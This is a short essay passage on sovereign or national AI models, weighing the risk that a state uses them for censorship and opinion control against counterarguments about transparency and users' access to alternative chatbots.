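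The most serious objection is that a state could use a national model to control opinion. Tanner and colleagues warn that the language of sovereignty can legitimise censorship and surveillance, especially in countries without democratic and transparent institutions. Such a model might add to diversity worldwide while reducing it at home. Defenders can reply that foreign companies also choose what users read, and that governments have censored for years without owning a model. Publishing the model's principles and training data would also help outsiders notice political interference.

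The harm a censored national model does depends heavily on what else people can use. Someone who gets an evasive answer about a banned protest can ask another chatbot the same question in a minute. If the government has blocked the other chatbots, most people will be left with the evasive answer.
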